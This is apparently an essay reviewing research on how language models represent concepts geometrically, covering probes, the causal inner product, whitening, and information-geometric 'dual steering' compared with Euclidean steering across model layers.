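*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces a curve of this kind through a whole computation, in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the line already contains. Its average hidden states for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the part of the hidden state in those six dimensions with the average for another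 count changed where the model broke the line.

A linear probe predicts the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), even though the model does not store it along a single line. A successful probe is therefore poor evidence that a feature is one-dimensional. The simplex theorem is also not a useful guide here. A simplex would need 149 dimensions if the model could assign any probabilities to all 150 counts, but six are enough because neighbouring counts are similar and their probabilities rarely have to vary independently.

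The last step, predicting whether a line break is needed, is linear again. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, and that a flat boundary separates the cases that need a line break from those that do not.

### Output tokens and the final layer

The group's definitions have more serious limits for concepts that have no list of words. One can list the words for animals but not the truthful words, because "Paris" is a true answer to one question and a false answer to another. A sycophantic answer, one that tells users what they want to hear, can likewise be "yes" or "no". Park and colleagues define concepts broadly enough to include truthfulness and sycophancy, but their theorems about vector lengths and hierarchy rely on word lists.

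The restriction to the final layer causes a related problem. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on a 28-layer model in which probes and steering for truthfulness, sycophancy and several other concepts worked best at layer 15. They argue that researchers who cite the group's theorems to justify such work claim more than the theorems prove. Park and colleagues accept this limit. Their whitening step works only at the final layer, and they call the geometry of internal layers "an important open question".

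Internal layers are a harder case, partly because a word has no fixed vector there. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the sensory properties of the thing the word names. The most common direction of movement accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variation. They consider steering with a single vector a useful approximation that discards meaningful differences between words.

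Hierarchy, at least, has a linear form in the middle of the network. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (April 2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied chains such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, including names that span several tokens. For each subject area and level of the hierarchy, they fitted a linear map between the hidden states of children and parents, then tested it on branches left out of the fit. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

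In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of items that the method assigned to the right parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations, compared with 29% to 47% for simple averages. Adding and subtracting the resulting vectors made the model favour a chosen wrong parent in 35% to 67% of cases. This changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a "soccer player", but failed to change LeBron James from a basketball player to a tennis player. These figures cover only facts the model already got right.

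Sakata and colleagues found that information about hierarchies occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. These dimensions were mostly different for each subject area, but the arrangement inside them was similar. They did not test whether parents are orthogonal to the differences between children and parents, and they note that Park's estimation method does not apply to intermediate layers. Their hierarchies also consist of things with names, so the results do not help define truthfulness or sycophancy.

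## Whether one flat geometry is the right one

The right angles and simplices in the group's theorems depend on using the same inner product in every context. The model's outputs can't determine that inner product, so Park and colleagues need extra assumptions to arrive at whitening.

Veitch and his coauthors assume that a causal inner product exists, that the readings of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space, which takes 4,096 in LLaMA-2. They tested the lack of correlation in LLaMA-2, and it held for the separable concepts they plotted. But the correlation between two readings equals the cosine between the two concepts after whitening, so the test only repeats the orthogonality result.

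These assumptions still allow more than one inner product. An inner product in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and making d concepts orthogonal fixes only d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d numbers set the relative lengths of the concepts' axes, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1. In the toy vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", this choice gave a square. If we stretch the square until the language side is three times as long, sex and language are still orthogonal, but the angle between the male-to-female side and the diagonal from "king" to "reine" grows from 45 to about 72 degrees. The assumptions therefore fix the right angles between separable concepts but not other angles, such as the one between "mammal" and "bird".

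Whitening removes the dependence on coordinates, since whitening again after a change of coordinates gives the same angles, but other choices would do this too. The covariance behind the causal inner product gives a rare token the same weight as "the". Weighting tokens by how often they occur would give a different inner product that also doesn't depend on coordinates. The group uses equal weights because separable concepts may be correlated in ordinary text.

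### Revealed or created

In an appendix to the ICLR paper, Park and colleagues repeat the parent-child test on Gemma-2B with the ordinary Euclidean inner product, centring the token vectors but not whitening them. The cosines are no longer close to 0. The group takes this as a sign that the causal inner product reveals a structure that the raw coordinates distort. A sceptic can reply that whitening creates the structure, because it makes most token vectors nearly orthogonal, and the cosines are then close to 0 because the child's tokens are a subset of the parent's.

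This comparison doesn't show which of the two readings is right. With shuffled, centred vectors, set inclusion makes the expected value of (c − p) · p zero under any inner product, but individual values spread further from zero when a few directions dominate. For example, if half of every token's squared length lay along one direction, any two tokens would have a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5. Shuffled vectors might therefore fail the Euclidean test too. A shuffled control with the Euclidean product would show whether they do, but the group does not report one.

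Word pairs provide better evidence for the causal inner product. In Gemma-2B, the causal product between the 27 concepts of the ICML paper shows a sensible pattern, and the Euclidean product does not. In LLaMA-2, the Euclidean product already makes most separable concepts orthogonal, which surprised Park and colleagues, but whitening still brings some related concepts closer together. For example, English-to-French has a low Euclidean product with the other language pairs. After whitening, it has a high product with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish but stays nearly orthogonal to German-to-Spanish. Four equally spaced language vectors would give this pattern, because English-to-French shares a language with the first two pairs but not the third, whereas a transformation that only pushed all vectors towards right angles would not.

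### Probes are not steering vectors

The causal inner product also lets Veitch and coauthors use one vector both to read a concept and to change it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (September 2026), Yao, Li and Liu argue that a steering vector, which changes a concept, is a displacement, while a probe, which reads it, is a function. Researchers store both as lists of d numbers and often compare them directly, but a change of coordinates affects them differently.

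Suppose a steering vector and a probe are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. Now multiply the first coordinate of every representation by ten. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), while the probe must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine falls to about 0.2, although the model behaves the same. Yao, Li and Liu prove that the only rule that turns probes into steering vectors consistently in all coordinate systems is the one that always returns zero, so one has to choose an inner product first. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between information that a probe can read and information that the model uses.

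Veitch's group and Golechha and colleagues disagree partly about which inner product supports the orthogonality claim. Yao, Li and Liu reduce the dispute to this question, but even if both sides accepted the causal inner product, they would still disagree about what it shows, because shuffled vectors also give parent-child cosines near zero under it.

One could object that a trained model has particular coordinates, so its raw angles are facts about that model. Yao, Li and Liu accept this but reply that another training run might produce different angles, and that researchers should show the angles are stable before generalising from them.

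### Distances between predictions

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, published at ICML in 2026, Park and colleagues themselves give up the single inner product. They argue that two context vectors should count as close if the model makes similar predictions from them. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two predictions:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)].

D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are the same, and large when Q gives little probability to an outcome that is likely under P. It usually differs from D(Q ‖ P).

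No fixed inner product can match this measure, because it would give a step the same length wherever the step starts, while the divergence depends on the starting point. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a step raises the log-odds of the first by 1. From even odds, the step raises that token's probability from 50% to 73%, a divergence of 0.12. From log-odds of 6, it raises the probability from 99.75% to 99.91%, a divergence of only 0.0009.

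For a small step δ, the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀ Cov[γ | λ] δ, where the covariance weights each token vector by its current probability. The causal inner product measures steps in the context space with the same formula, but weights all tokens equally. The two agree when the context makes every token equally likely, which no ordinary text does.

KL divergence is still a choice, and it measures differences in predictions, not in meanings. If one context makes "sofa" 99% likely and "couch" 1% likely, and another context swaps those probabilities, the divergence between them is the same as it would be with "volcano" in place of "couch".

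### Two kinds of halfway

Besides its vector λ, each context has what the group calls a dual coordinate,

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ],

which is the average of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. It belongs to the token space. Both λ and φ describe the same prediction, but a straight line in one is generally a curve in the other.

Suppose that one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.099, and that another context swaps the two cities. Halfway between them in λ, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its two values. "The" rises to 0.62 and each city gets 0.19. Halfway in φ, the probabilities are plain averages, so each city gets 0.45 and "the" stays at 0.099. (With a full vocabulary, the model may only be able to approximate the plain average.)

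Interpolating in λ thus behaves like AND, since it favours what both contexts allow, and interpolating in φ behaves like OR. Park and colleagues found the same contrast in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. A picture of a black-and-white dog became much more likely halfway in λ between "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either end.

They conclude that "a flat geometry cannot suffice" to capture how the model encodes meaning. The two kinds of midpoint show that a straight line in λ is not the only sensible path between two contexts. The stronger argument against a fixed inner product is that the same step can have very different effects in different contexts.

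### What logit differences leave out

The new paper also criticises the group's earlier steering tests, which measured how the log-odds between chosen words changed. In the ICLR paper, the average change was 5.13 on target and −0.06 off target for the plant-to-animal vector, and 14.42 and −0.15 for the scientist-to-contestant vector. These figures don't measure how much probability moves to words outside the comparison.

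Suppose that after "He is my", the model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.1, "friend" 0.2 and "buddy" 0.1. A steering vector adds 0, 3, 4 and 4 to their logits. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" rise by 3, as intended, and "friend" stays twice as likely as "buddy", so the steering would pass a test based on logit differences. But the combined probability of "friend" and "buddy" rises from 0.30 to 0.86, while the probability of "mother" rises only from 0.10 to 0.11.

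The group's earlier definitions do not rule this out, because they only require concepts that are separable from sex or subordinate to it to stay unchanged. The choice between "friend" and a word for a parent is neither separable nor subordinate, because "friend" has no male and female versions.

A better-chosen fixed vector can't solve the problem in every context, because adding it always changes the logits by the same amounts, and the changes needed depend on the starting probabilities. If "father" starts at 0.6 and "mother" at 0.1, raising the log-odds of "mother" over "father" by 3 while leaving "friend" at 0.2 and "buddy" at 0.1 requires changing the logits of "father" and "mother" by about −1.32 and +1.68. If "father" starts at 0.1 and "mother" at 0.6, the changes must be about −2.85 and +0.15.

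### Dual steering

Park and colleagues start from a probe β that gives the probability of a concept as

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β · λ + b),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. What they call Euclidean steering adds the probe to the context vector, λ_t = λ_0 + tβ. This is the mismatch that Yao, Li and Liu describe. Dual steering adds the probe to the dual coordinate instead:

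φ(λ_t) = φ(λ_0) + tβ.

They prove that if a context vector minimises the divergence D(P_λ0 ‖ P_λ) from the original prediction among all those with a given probe reading, β · λ = c, then it lies on the dual steering path. This follows because the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0), and at a minimum under this constraint the gradient must be a multiple of β.

The second part of the theorem assumes that predictions factorise. In the example, P("mother") would be the probability of "female" times the probability of "parent", while "friend" would have a probability of its own. The divergence then splits in two:

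D(P_λ0 ‖ P_λ) = m · D(concept) + D(everything else),

where m is the total probability of the paired words before steering. A given probe reading fixes the first term, so dual steering also minimises the second, which measures the unwanted changes. If we reverse the order of the divergence, as Euclidean steering in effect does, m becomes the total probability of the paired words after steering. The divergence can then fall if probability moves from "father" and "mother" to words like "friend".

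Factorisation is a strong assumption. If "king" is ten times as likely as "queen" in some context, "actor" must also be ten times as likely as "actress" there. For this to hold at every vector the theorem covers, the vectors from male words to their female counterparts must all have the same length and direction. Real token vectors meet this condition only roughly.

There is also a practical obstacle. Since φ is an average of token vectors, it can't leave their convex hull. When the model is almost certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", φ is near the edge of the hull and may have no room to move in the direction of β. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps in λ, and find the direction v of each one by solving

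(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β,

with α = 0.005. After each step they recompute the covariance, using only the 20,000 most likely tokens to save time. When the model is nearly certain and the covariance is tiny, v is almost parallel to β, so the method starts with something close to Euclidean steering. This spreads out the probabilities until the covariance can guide the path.

### Tests on text and images

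Park and colleagues tested dual steering on two models. On Gemma-3-4B they tried to change verb forms and to switch from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2 they tried to change colour, shape and object. For Gemma they used contexts from web text in which the three most likely tokens all belonged to one side of the concept and had a total probability of at least 0.7.

They measured unwanted effects by how much the total probability of the paired words changed (it should stay constant), the KL divergence between the off-target predictions before and after steering, and how much the off-target items changed rank. Both methods pushed the probability of the target concept close to 1, and dual steering generally did better on all three measures.

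One example uses Euclidean steering to change "maintain" to "maintains" after the context "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Partway through, the steering gave a lot of probability to "to". In MetaCLIP-2, steering from a cat to a dog the same way temporarily ranked a picture of both animals first.

Euclidean steering does well when the total probability of the paired words stays roughly constant. This often happens when the steering vector is the difference between the average context vectors of two groups, such as "He is the" and "She is the". On several concepts, Euclidean steering with such vectors also kept the off-target divergence low, although it still changed the ranks more. The objection about confusing probes with displacements does not apply to these vectors, because they are already displacements. This is also a common way to make steering vectors, so the advantage over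 Euclidean steering with a probe overstates what most users would gain.

The tests also leave out an obvious comparison with the ICML paper's method, which steers with Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the concept's token vector. Dual steering would take the same direction from a context that makes all tokens equally likely. Because the tests compare dual steering with Euclidean steering instead, they do not show how much the changing geometry adds to whitening.

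The probes were not ideal either. The theorem assumes that the probe reading determines the target concept's probability, but at the same reading, steered vectors usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts did. Steering is more useful in earlier layers, but both the theory and the tests cover only the softmax layer, where one could also edit the output probabilities directly.

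### Steering in earlier layers

Steering in those layers is often unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering worked more reliably when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated positive from negative examples well. Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

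These are correlations, and a curved or multidimensional representation is only one possible cause. Braun also found that steering vectors from different types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. One would expect this if the output hardly depends on many of the directions in which the vectors differ. In that case, the ordinary cosine between two steering vectors is a poor guide to whether they have the same effect.

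*FishBack* (2026) extends the group's information geometry to these layers. Let H be the covariance Cov[γ | λ] at the output, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the final context vector responds to small changes in an earlier layer. A small change in the earlier layer then has a squared length given by

G = JᵀHJ.

At the final layer, J is the identity matrix and the method reduces to a small step of dual steering. At an earlier layer, G depends on all the computation between that layer and the final one.

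In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested how well this matrix, G, predicts changes in output. Across 99 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the range was 0.948 to 1.224. These changes were small, and G varies over the course of larger ones. Picozzi reports that steering and related methods based on G produced up to a hundred times less off-target change than their Euclidean counterparts.

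The work also identifies a weakness that applies to the group's algorithm, which adds a stabilising term, αI, to the matrix before inverting it. Picozzi found that the steering direction did not depend on the coordinates when this term changed with them, but varied substantially with the coordinates when the term was always the identity matrix. The group's use of αI therefore brings back some of the dependence on coordinates that information geometry was meant to remove.

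Picozzi also averaged G over a set of reference prompts and used the average to find changes that worked on new prompts and disturbed the reference prompts less than Euclidean changes did. The average is itself a single inner product, so a flat geometry may still be a useful approximation if it comes from contexts like those in which one wants to steer.
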